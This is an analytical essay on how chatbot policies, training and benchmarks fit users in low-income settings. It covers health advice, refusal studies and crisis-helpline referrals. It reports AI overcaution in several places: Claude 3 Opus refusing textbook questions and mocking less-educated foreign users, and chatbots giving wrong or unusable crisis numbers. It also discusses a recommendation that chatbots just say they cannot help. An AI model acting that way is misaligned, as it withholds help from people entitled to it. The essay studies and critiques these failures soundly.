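Mowshowitz still considers the two versions similar in practice. The levels of authority work much as before, and the red-line principles, which contain the 2025 document's sentence on localisation, are unchanged. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in low-income settings, because the difficult cases there are those in which good professional practice conflicts with the user's circumstances.

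### Usage policies and the lawyers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* apply to the people and organisations that use its models. In a November 2025 copy, they forbid "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement".

Under the two documents, a developer can lift the Model Spec's limit on definitive advice, but must involve someone with a licence if it then gives tailored medical advice. A health ministry can do that easily. So can a clinic in Kenya staffed by clinical officers, who hold licences and deliver much of the country's primary care. It is harder for a charity that wants to reach villages with no licensed professional, where a fuller answer might help most. How much harder depends on whether OpenAI would accept a doctor's advance approval of the service's standard advice as "appropriate involvement",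 or would expect a doctor to review individual conversations.

The clause probably has more to do with legal liability than with the needs of a typical user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its three goals. Rich-country conditions may therefore shape the rules through legal risk, whatever raters prefer. A company is most exposed to lawsuits where courts work and people can afford to sue, so it has reason to write its rules for those places and apply them everywhere. The explanation is plausible, but the published texts can't confirm it, because a company worried only about its users' safety might write the same clause.

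The clause also shows the risk of inferring a model's behaviour from policy documents. After OpenAI updated its policies on 29 October 2025, people wrongly concluded from the text that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medical and legal questions in the same way, and rumours spread online. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* explains that earlier versions already had the line about licences, and that the update only unified the rules across OpenAI's products. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, said that ChatGPT was never a substitute for professional advice but could still help people understand health and legal questions.

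The Model Spec is better evidence, because OpenAI trains its models to follow it. But the company acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same admission about the new version. The text can show what OpenAI wants and who may change it, but only the model's answers can show how often it tells a parent to see a doctor and whether mentioning the three-hour walk changes that advice.

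### Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have and contains fewer fixed rules. In the preamble, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

The January 2026 version tends to discourage automatic referral. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation, motivated by care rather than defensive caution, and it considers unhelpful answers to have real downsides. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates a risk. When someone's life is in danger, Claude should always at least point to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the organisation running the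 service has instructed otherwise.

That "or" matters in a village without an ambulance, where basic safety information may be the only help people can use. On paper, this approach suits a poor setting better than a fixed rule on licensed advice. But it also relies more on the model's judgement, and a model that learned mostly from examples with a doctor nearby may still refer people to one.

### Who rates the answers

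Written rules affect a model only through examples, ratings and automated grading, and companies disclose much less about these than about the rules. One of the fuller accounts is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) cites it for the claim that OpenAI aligned the model with mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. In the InstructGPT paper's small survey of its raters, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

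A rater's nationality is weak evidence about the conditions a model learns to assume. A rater in Dhaka may know very well what it's like to live far from a good hospital, but raters use the company's guide to pick the reply the company would want. If the company's preferred replies include a referral, raters from Dhaka and Boston may both choose a reply that has one. People who rate English text on a computer for a living are also unlikely to be typical of a poor district. It would be more useful to know the guide's instructions on referral, and how many of the requests mention a place or a missing service.

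Many developers no longer rely on human raters for every comparison. Ryan and colleagues studied four chat models. Meta used human feedback for one of them, Llama 2 Chat, but kept both the ratings and the sample answers private. The ratings for the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Any habits GPT-4 had acquired from its own training could therefore pass to models built by other organisations, and asking those organisations where their raters lived would not reveal the source.

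### What tuning changed in nine small models

In the same study, Ryan and colleagues tested nine small open models to compare behaviour before and after post-training. Two were base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which had learned only from bulk text. Three had also learned to imitate sample answers, and the other four were chat models that had finished their training. All nine are tiny and old by today's standards, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but it still helps show at which stage of training a bias enters.

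The first test used transcripts of a word game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. One player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model read each transcript up to the moment before the correct guess and then had to name the word. Before post-training, the Llama model managed this about 5% of the time and the Mistral model about 8%, with little difference between the three groups. Imitating sample answers then raised accuracy by very different amounts:

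| Training step | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +15.2 points | +20.3 points | +29.3 points |
| Mistral to OpenChat | +20.3 points | +27.9 points | +36.3 points |

The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Nearly all of the change came from training on sample answers, and little from the later training on comparisons. At least on this measure, the people who supplied the sample answers mattered more than the people who rated the replies.

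All three groups nevertheless ended up with a better model than before, though it works better for some than for others. Atkinson and Stiglitz, by contrast, described progress in rich countries that leaves poorer countries' techniques unchanged. The game also measures only how well a model understands different kinds of English, so a model could do well on it and still refer a Nigerian farmer to a soil laboratory that doesn't exist.

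In a second test, Ryan and colleagues compared the models' opinions with people's, using 245 questions from a large set of international surveys that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how each country's respondents had answered. After post-training, every model had moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but there was no clear shift relative to Australia, Brazil and Germany. Brazil is a middle-income country, so the results do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. They also concern values, such as opinions on religion or politics, rather than which services a user can reach.

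The study's oddest result concerns Starling's reward model, the second model that scores replies during training. It gave higher scores to a chatbot that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to come from the Middle East or Africa. On 554 opinionated questions about countries, taken from Reddit, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on average. Yet the chat model trained with those scores did not seem to pick up the bias. One possible reason is that few training requests touched on where anyone came from. Bias in a reward model therefore does not prove that the chatbot is biased. The same caution applies to the earlier example, in which the Boston reply won 77% of comparisons, because a preference has to come up often enough in training to affect the chatbot.

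Tülu was meant to be an English model, but about 13% of its sample answers turned out to be in other languages, and its reading comprehension improved in most of the languages tested. Bengali, with 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples, was an exception, and the model got worse at finding answers in a Bengali passage. A modest number of sample answers that mention long walks and missing clinics might similarly improve advice, though nobody has shown this.

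Later work on culture is also mixed. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which major GPT models matched English-speaking and Protestant European countries more closely than many others. It also cites research in which the match depended on the language of the prompt and of the pretraining text, so post-training can't be the only cause. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) followed successive OpenAI models and found that their answers moved closer to people's values in Kenya, Nigeria and every other English-speaking country tested except New Zealand. New Zealand is a rich country, so this exception would be hard to explain if the training pulled answers only towards rich countries.

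### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known attempt to score how well models handle local conditions. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. The 262 doctors who wrote the criteria had practised in 60 countries between them. One of the benchmark's seven themes is global health, which covers how well a model adapts to local diseases, resources and ways of delivering care.

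Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Another AI model reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the total of those points divided by the most that a reply could earn. Suppose, with invented criteria, that the fever question mentions the Malawian village and the three-hour walk, and that a doctor writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists a danger sign that needs urgent care | +10 |
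| Recommends a prompt malaria test | +10 |
| Advises having a health worker see the child | +5 |
| Allows for the three-hour walk in saying when to leave | +5 |
| Relies on a service the village lacks | −5 |

The Boston reply earns 10 points for the danger sign and 5 for the referral, and loses 5 for the nurse line, for a total of 10 out of 30, or 33%. A reply that adds malaria and omits the nurse line, but ignores the walk, gets 25 out of 30, or 83%. A doctor who has only worked in cities might leave out the last two criteria. The Boston reply would then score 60%, and the reply that ignores the walk would get full marks.

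So the result depends heavily on what the doctor who wrote the rubric thought to include. The doctors have practised in sixty countries, but a doctor can practise in Malawi without ever working in a village clinic, and doctors everywhere have reason to value medical visits. Some health rubrics take points off for a missing referral. Training a model on such a rubric directly teaches it to refer patients, and its score on a similar test will then rise whether or not patients can follow the advice.

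HealthBench is still good evidence for the more hopeful reading. OpenAI paid doctors to write grading criteria that reward answers suited to the local setting. In the company's first results, models scored lower on global health than on emergency referrals, as one would expect if models are better at referring people than at adapting to where they live. However, those models are now well out of date, and the global health theme may simply be harder.

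A theme's average also does not separate how a model answers by default from how it answers when given context. Separating the two would require the earlier test, which asks the question with and without the village, and judges who know the district.

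## Refusals that depend on who seems to be asking

HealthBench gives a model credit for using information about a patient's surroundings, but details about the user can also make a model less helpful. In 2024, three MIT researchers found that Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, refused about three times as many questions when a short biography described the user as a foreigner with little schooling. The other two models they tested showed no such rise, and all three are now long out of date.

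### The MIT experiment

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions in English. They used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which play on common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Each question came after a short user biography, which varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. As a control, the models also answered the questions without a biography. A reply that picked none of the choices counted as a refusal.

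One educated user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, hunting and fixing old cars. Alexei also fishes and fixes cars, but he comes from a Russian village and writes broken English. The percentages of questions refused were:

| User biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
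| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused more often only when users were both less educated and foreign. It refused less educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography, and educated foreigners about as often.

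The researchers also read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with under 1% for educated users and for the other models. In one reply, Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Claude refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, female health, weapons, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks, though it answered the same questions correctly for others. When one villager asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude called this a personal medical matter for a doctor and suggested a different subject. This is the most worrying example for low-income settings, because the user asked for a fact from a school textbook and was referred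 to a doctor they might not be able to see.

### Education, phrasing or country

Kabbara suggests in MIT News' *Study* that training may encourage models to withhold information from some users to avoid misinforming them, even when the model has the right answer. This behavior would come from post-training. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only finished models, so it can't confirm it.

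Some of the replies suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the model may have been playing the character in the biography instead of answering him. Asked about beating inflation, Claude answered as if it were the villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another reply, it put on a country drawl and said it regretted that its schooling had never covered amniotic eggs. Role-play can't explain the ovulation reply, though, because that reply addresses the user directly.

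Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated with a language model were caricatures and may have overstated the results. People rarely mention their taste in folk music before asking a science question. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may learn similar details, but in a less exaggerated form.

The country comparison used only the United States, Iran and China, none of which the World Bank classifies as low-income. For educated users, whose biographies were based on those of real PhD students, country made essentially no difference to GPT-4's or Llama's accuracy. Claude did worse for Iranian users than with no biography, but it did better for Chinese users on TruthfulQA, a pattern that national wealth explains poorly.

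For less educated users, GPT-4's accuracy on the science questions fell from 96% to 93 or 94%, and Llama's fell from 89% to between 74 and 77%. Both models' accuracy for these users differed little across the three countries. Claude's accuracy varied more by country, falling from 96% with no biography to about 92% for less educated Americans, 84% for less educated Chinese users and 80% for less educated Iranians.

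Less educated users also wrote differently, so the researchers made more pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and identical hobbies. GPT-4 then showed no significant differences, which suggests that phrasing caused at least some of its earlier drop. Claude's accuracy on the science questions was still lower for the less educated user, falling from 94.1% to 91.7% in the American pair and from 94.8% to 69.3% in the Iranian pair. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so irrelevant text may simply have lowered its accuracy.

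### Newer models

In the most useful recent study, *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) also gave models user biographies, then asked them questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The user's education changed refusal rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points in two Llama models. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, refused 2.4% of the time, and no trait changed that rate by more than 5 percentage points.

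Claude Haiku 5.5 refused much more often, 17.9% of the time overall and 72% on abortion. Its refusal rate varied most with users' politics, from 12% for ideologically neutral users to 26% for conservative ones. So user biographies still affect refusals in some models. But refusing to rate an abortion policy on a five-point scale is quite different from refusing to say when ovulation occurs, and many people would prefer that a chatbot not rate abortion policies.

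Results also vary a great deal with the task. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer an abortion survey as various people. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 61% of the people without a high-school education and 4% of those with some college. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the same model and found only a small education effect. Age may explain part of the difference, since some of the survey refusals mentioned a minor, and a person who hasn't finished high school may well be one.

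Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, argue that researchers have overestimated how much personas affect refusals. They told 16 open models to adopt personas that varied by gender, race, religion or disability, and then gave them harmless tasks. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, for example, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. In Google's Gemma models, refusals rose from 0.2% in an early 7B version to 13% in the second-generation 9B version. The study didn't test personas that varied by education or country.

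In studies that vary nationality, the countries that draw refusals have more in common politically than economically. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to name the emotion that a person of a given nationality would feel. The refusals came mainly from Llama 3.2 and clustered on countries such as North Korea, Afghanistan, Iraq, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. The World Bank classes North Korea and Afghanistan as low-income and Saudi Arabia as high-income. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean items and 20 of 60 American ones, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. It also warns that standard bias tests discard refusals before scoring, so they miss this kind of difference.

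*Need or Reputation?* (2026) tested the effect of national income directly by asking models which of several people should receive scarce academic resources, such as paywalled articles or unpublished data. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries, and mostly lost their preference for the Global South when the countries had the same income. Two smaller open models, Gemma and Llama, favoured the Global North whatever the income. The large commercial models treated poverty as a reason to help in this test, but they may not do so when answering health questions.

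Results from other studies are also mixed. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found that GPT-4o predicted drug side effects less accurately for highly educated users, the reverse of the MIT pattern. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models gave simpler explanations to students with low-income profiles, in both India and the United States. Simpler explanations may help struggling students, but family income is a poor way to identify them.

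### Languages and dialects

Most users reveal something about themselves through how they write, even if they never describe themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared dialect with self-description by asking Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia. In some requests, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. Other requests had no biography, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

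Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, while Qwen never refused. Nearly 98% of the Gemma responses counted as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so they mostly delayed the user rather than denying him help. Out of about 2,200 requests from each kind of user, Gemma evaded 630 from the user who said he was Black, 116 written in African American English and 16 written in Singaporean English.

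Haq and Saldías's own counts suggest a simpler explanation than a "dialect jailbreak", their term for dialect switching off the model's caution. Adding any biography seems to have caused most of the evasions, and the stated race seems to have increased them further. Gemma evaded only 95 requests in standard English with no biography, slightly fewer than in African American English. The white and Singaporean biographies together produced the remaining 848 evasions, or 424 each on average.

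Models can refuse too much or too little depending on the language. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that the old Llama 2 models refused more harmless requests in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. Japan is a rich country, so this looks like uneven safety training rather than a bias against poor places. In languages with little text online, the better-documented problem is that models refuse too little. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refuse harmful requests less often in them while still answering harmless ones. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in Somali and English, notes that safety research still centres on English. Somali speakers may therefore get less protection than English speakers, along with fewer unnecessary refusals.

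Tone also varies with language. Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations from May 2026, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. The Decoder reports that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more inclined to question assumptions and correct details in English and Russian. This could be partly because people may use Claude for different things in different languages. If that doesn't explain the difference, a Hindi speaker with a mistaken belief about a medicine might get a pleasant reply where an English speaker would get a correction.

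### Income labels on patients

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a much larger experiment on medical advice by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They suggested advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones.

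Recommending more care doesn't always help patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results in which models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups, with no clinical reason.

GPT-5 has the same problem. When Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on it with 500 cases in *New Model, Old Risks?*, it did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that three Chinese models also varied their medical output with a patient's income and insurance, and less often with education.

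Recommending fewer scans can be a good adaptation to a poor setting, since advice to get a CT scan is useless in a Malawian health centre with no scanner. But Omar's patients were already in an emergency department, and the label "low-income" doesn't indicate whether that department has a scanner. If it has one, two patients with the same symptoms should get the same scan. Anyone testing whether models adapt to scarcity has to state what is scarce, or they may reward models for giving poor people less care.

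### What a refusal costs

A refusal matters more when the user has no other quick source for an answer. Suppose this is true of 5% of users in Boston and 60% in a remote village (both shares are invented). If a model refuses 3% of questions in both places, 1.5 of every 1,000 questions go unanswered in Boston and 18 in the village, or 12 times as many. If it refuses 11% in the village, as Claude 3 Opus did for less educated foreigners, 66 go unanswered there, or 44 times as many as in Boston. Most of the difference comes from the lack of alternatives, so a model that refuses everyone at the same rate can still leave the village much worse off.

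Direct tests of this are hard to find, at least for contraception. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) comes close to the right setting. Its chatbot, built on the old GPT-3.5, took questions in Nepali from people across Nepal, and experts labelled the replies for accuracy and safety. To measure the harm from a refusal, researchers would also have to find out what people did next. Someone who can't get an answer about a missed contraceptive pill might ask a pharmacist, get wrong advice from a friend, or do nothing. The same goes for a parent who asks about a dose of paracetamol, or a farmer who asks how long to keep children out of a sprayed field.

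Answering also carries risk. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users, and argues that evaluators need detailed knowledge of a user's situation to judge whether advice is safe. A wrong dose stated confidently may do more harm than a refusal, especially where nobody is around to catch the mistake.

Outright refusals of harmless questions seem to have become rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though it handled harmful ones somewhat worse than other recent Claude models did. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a refusal rate of 0.06% on harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Opus 4.6. Research on ChatGPT's health answers even hints that newer models may refuse too little.

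A low average refusal rate can hide a problem for a small group. If 1% of users had 5% of their harmless questions refused, and nobody else had any refused, the overall rate would be only 0.05%. A developer would notice the problem only by testing the same harmless questions with different users.

### Bearing on the three predictions

The MIT study can't test whether default behaviour suits rich countries better, because its questions have the same right answers everywhere. A question about when in the cycle ovulation happens, for example, has the same answer in Boston and Malawi. Claude's default behaviour wasn't the problem here, since Claude refused far fewer questions when it was given no biography than when the biography described a less educated foreigner.

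The evidence gives little support to the prediction that models serve people worse the more their conditions differ from those in rich countries. Claude 3 Opus fits the prediction loosely, because its answers got worse for people from outside the United States with little schooling. But GPT-4 and Llama hardly distinguished between countries, and in the academic-resources test the commercial models favoured people from poor countries.

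The third prediction, that a model's answers suit users better when it has context about them, looks weaker. The biographies made Claude's answers worse, and an income label led models to recommend fewer tests for the same illness. But these details described the person and left out what care they could reach. "The clinic is three hours away" gives a model information it needs to advise a parent well, whereas "I left school at ten" mostly gives it a stereotype. A fairer test would add each sentence separately to a question about a child's fever and check whether a current model gives more help with the first, and no less with the second, than it gives with neither.

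## Crisis numbers that do not work where the user lives

When someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide, it usually gives them the number of a crisis line. This is the clearest case of a chatbot assuming that a service exists where the user lives, because the number either reaches someone who can help or it doesn't. Advice to see a doctor is harder to evaluate, since the patient may reach one late or see a nurse instead.

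### Twenty-nine chatbots tested in Poland

In 2025, three researchers in Poland, Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski, published a test of 29 chatbots in *Scientific Reports*. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, they based their messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess suicide risk. The first message mentioned only depression, and the last described an imminent attempt. The researchers checked whether each chatbot responded consistently, gave the right emergency number, recommended a specialist and made its limits clear.

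Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 29 chatbots, of which 24 were made for mental health and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Twenty-three chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for a different country. The researchers rated none of the 29 as adequate. They rated 15 as marginal, meaning that the chatbots did too little but didn't seem to increase the risk, and 14 as inadequate.

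Most of the wrong numbers were American. When the researchers told the chatbots where the user was, just over half gave the right number. If that means half of the same 23 chatbots, correct answers rose from five to about twelve. The rest still didn't give the right number after being told the country.

The earlier results are now old, and some chatbots had improved within months. In December 2025, a reporter for The Verge told several chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave correct numbers for the reporter's country. When the reporter used a VPN to appear to be in other countries, they did the same for those countries. This suggests that they were using a location signal, so the user didn't have to know that location mattered. Several other chatbots failed to give the right number at first.

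### Looking the number up

The usual fix is a directory of helplines. ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, maintains one with helplines around the world and checks it daily. When an AI company's system detects signs of a crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available human-run service nearby (The Express Tribune, 2026). OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT users now see helplines chosen by location and can message them with one click.

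Anthropic described a similar system in December 2025. A small separate model scans conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicide or self-harm, and a banner then shows services in the user's country. Claude doesn't need to supply the numbers from memory, which is safer because helplines close and change their numbers. In November 2025, Futurism found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, often gave wrong hotline numbers to a tester posing as a suicidal person.

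But a banner in an app doesn't change the model, which may still suggest an American number when it doesn't have the user's location. That matters for people who use the model through another organisation's product, like the Sierra Leonean teachers who used one through WhatsApp. Unless the organisation adds its own directory, its users may get whatever number the model produces from its training data.

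Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, found that models can lose protections when used outside the companies' own apps. In March 2026 they put 30 suicide-related questions to five models, 100 times each, both in those apps and through the application programming interfaces (APIs) that outside developers use. The models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered riskiest to answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the APIs.

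Cantor and colleagues gave the models no developer's instructions, so a carefully built service would probably do better than the second figure. They also didn't measure whether phone numbers were correct. Still, the same problem appears in one of their sample answers, where a user who named no country asked for advice about suicidal thoughts and the model gave numbers for the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

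### An American default and a rich-country default

Poland, which the World Bank classes as a high-income country, has many crisis lines. Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* lists five free 24-hour numbers, including lines for adults, lines for children and the general emergency number. A Polish user who received an American number therefore had local services available but wasn't told about them.

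A chatbot that gives a user in Warsaw a crisis number for Boston has an American default. This differs from a rich-country default, which is the assumption that every user has a crisis line to call. A chatbot could have the first fault without the second, for instance by giving an American number along with good advice for someone who can't reach any line. It could also give the correct number for every country and still have nothing useful to offer where no one answers.

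A directory fixes only the American default. Suppose that nine in ten people in one country can get through to a crisis line, compared with two in ten in another (both shares are invented). Suppose also that chatbots in both countries at first give the right number 22% of the time, which is the rate for five out of 23. The share of users who get both a right number and an answer is then:

| People who can get through to a line | Right number 22% of the time | Right number every time |
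|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |

The directory helps people in both countries, but it widens the gap between the countries from about 15 percentage points to 70. Once the wrong numbers are gone, missing services account for all the remaining difference.

The Polish researchers' remedy rests on a rich-country assumption that professional help is available. Pichowicz wants a chatbot in this situation to say plainly that it cannot help and that the user should seek professional help immediately. That reply is defensible in Warsaw, where professional help is a free call away, but in a village with no crisis line or mental health worker, it could leave the person with nobody to talk to.

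American assumptions also affect how researchers grade newer models. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent models on 718 simulated conversations in English, using criteria that clinicians wrote or revised for each conversation. The criteria assume American crisis services, and Rein and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence of safety elsewhere. A model could score well by recommending 988, the American crisis line, and be no better for someone in Malawi than the 2025 chatbots.

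### Whether anyone answers

ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries, an average of about nine per country. These totals don't show how coverage differs between rich and poor countries, or how many people can get through. A country with one line counts as covered even if the line has two volunteers, closes at night and takes calls only in the language of the capital. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe helplines as free but note that the phone company may charge its usual rates, which could prevent someone with no phone credit from calling.

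Figures on psychiatrists suggest that poorer countries also have less care to back up a helpline. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) reports that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. Sub-Saharan Africa has fewer than one per 500,000. This is only indirect evidence about helplines, because trained volunteers can staff one without a psychiatrist, but those volunteers have few places to refer callers who need further care.

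Most of the people a crisis referral is meant to save live outside the countries where the standard advice fits best. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) cites a World Health Organization figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. This doesn't mean that suicide is more common there, because those countries have a somewhat larger share of the world's population.

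Even in a rich country, referrals that work as intended can strain the service that receives them. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) describes an Irish messaging service that more young people are contacting because a chatbot sent them. They arrive in greater distress and take longer to calm, and when staff can't calm them, they bring in the emergency services. A small helpline with three people on shift and half-hour calls can take only six callers an hour, and it may have no ambulance to send.

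Saltz and Leibowicz note that fear of the police or of involuntary hospital treatment keeps some people from calling a crisis line even where one exists. Attempting suicide is still a crime in some countries, which gives people there another reason to keep quiet. If a chatbot insists that someone there call the emergency services, it could expose them to arrest or lead them to stop talking.

A bad referral can also do harm. Wroclaw Medical University warns that an app giving false information may create a false sense of security and even make the crisis worse. When a chatbot gives a number that may not work, it should probably say so and suggest something else to do if nobody answers.

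### What to offer besides a number

Clinicians already have a method that depends much less on a helpline, called a safety plan. It is a short written document, made with someone's help, that lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to and ways to put anything dangerous out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not in itself a safety plan, and argue that a chatbot that ends the conversation and shows a number isn't necessarily giving adequate support.

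Crisis workers also train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask a person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to someone who can give it. One participant in the consultations for Saltz and Leibowicz's primer asked whether chatbots could play this role. A chatbot can do the first two steps anywhere, but it can't make a referral unless there is somebody to refer the person to. In a village, that could be a trusted neighbour or a religious leader.

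Suppose someone in the Malawian village with the three-hour walk writes to a chatbot late at night. A good reply might ask whether they are in danger right now, and keep talking. It could help them choose someone to sit with them until morning, and ask that person to take away anything the user might use to hurt themselves, which in a farming household may include pesticides. If the user has already hurt themselves or swallowed something, the reply should tell them to set out for the health centre immediately, with company if possible. It could also give a helpline number, if there is one.

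Even this advice rests on assumptions. A relative may have caused the crisis, or may report it to the police, so the chatbot should ask whom the user feels safe with before it suggests telling anyone. The methods also come largely from clinics in rich countries, where a therapist helps write the plan and sees the patient again.

The models seem weakest at de-escalation, or calming the immediate crisis, which needs no local service. In the DistressBench test, the median model met only 46.0% of the criteria for de-escalation, compared with 70.3% of those for directing users to resources and 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content. The best model met 74.6% of the de-escalation criteria, so current technology can do better. However, that model also wrote much longer replies than most, with a median of 747 words, and a person in crisis may not read that far.

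In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared developers' approaches to users in crisis and found that they differed considerably. OpenAI had ChatGPT offer grounding exercises, which direct a distressed person's attention to their surroundings. Someone with no crisis line to call can still use these. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta left many of the safeguards for its Llama models to the developers who used them. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on suicide from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

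Anthropic now also offers Claude users a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the plan is free, takes about five minutes and needs no account. It is available in nine languages, including English, French and Portuguese, which many educated Africans read, but none of the nine is an African language. Anthropic recommends making the plan in a calmer moment and directs anyone in immediate danger back to a helpline or the emergency services.

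OpenAI's feature that lets ChatGPT contact someone the user trusts could work in a country with no helpline, as long as that person has a phone. But Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up. People in low-income settings would benefit most if the chatbot asked, during the conversation, who could come and sit with them.

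Of the three predictions, the one about supplied context has the most support here. Roughly twice as many of the 2025 chatbots gave the right crisis number when told the user's country, and ChatGPT and Gemini later needed only a location signal. The evidence for a rich-country default is weaker than it first looks, because the Polish study found a specifically American default. The prediction about distance remains open, since none of these tests compared users in a city that has a working helpline with users in a village that has none. Directories should make that comparison easier, because if a chatbot gives everyone the right number, an American default can no longer explain why it fails users in the village.

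## ChatGPT's health answers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

In a study of real conversations from four poorer countries, ChatGPT's most common failures included not mentioning a doctor when, by the study's standard, it should have. A default suited to rich countries would be expected to cause the opposite problem, sending people in poor countries to doctors too often.

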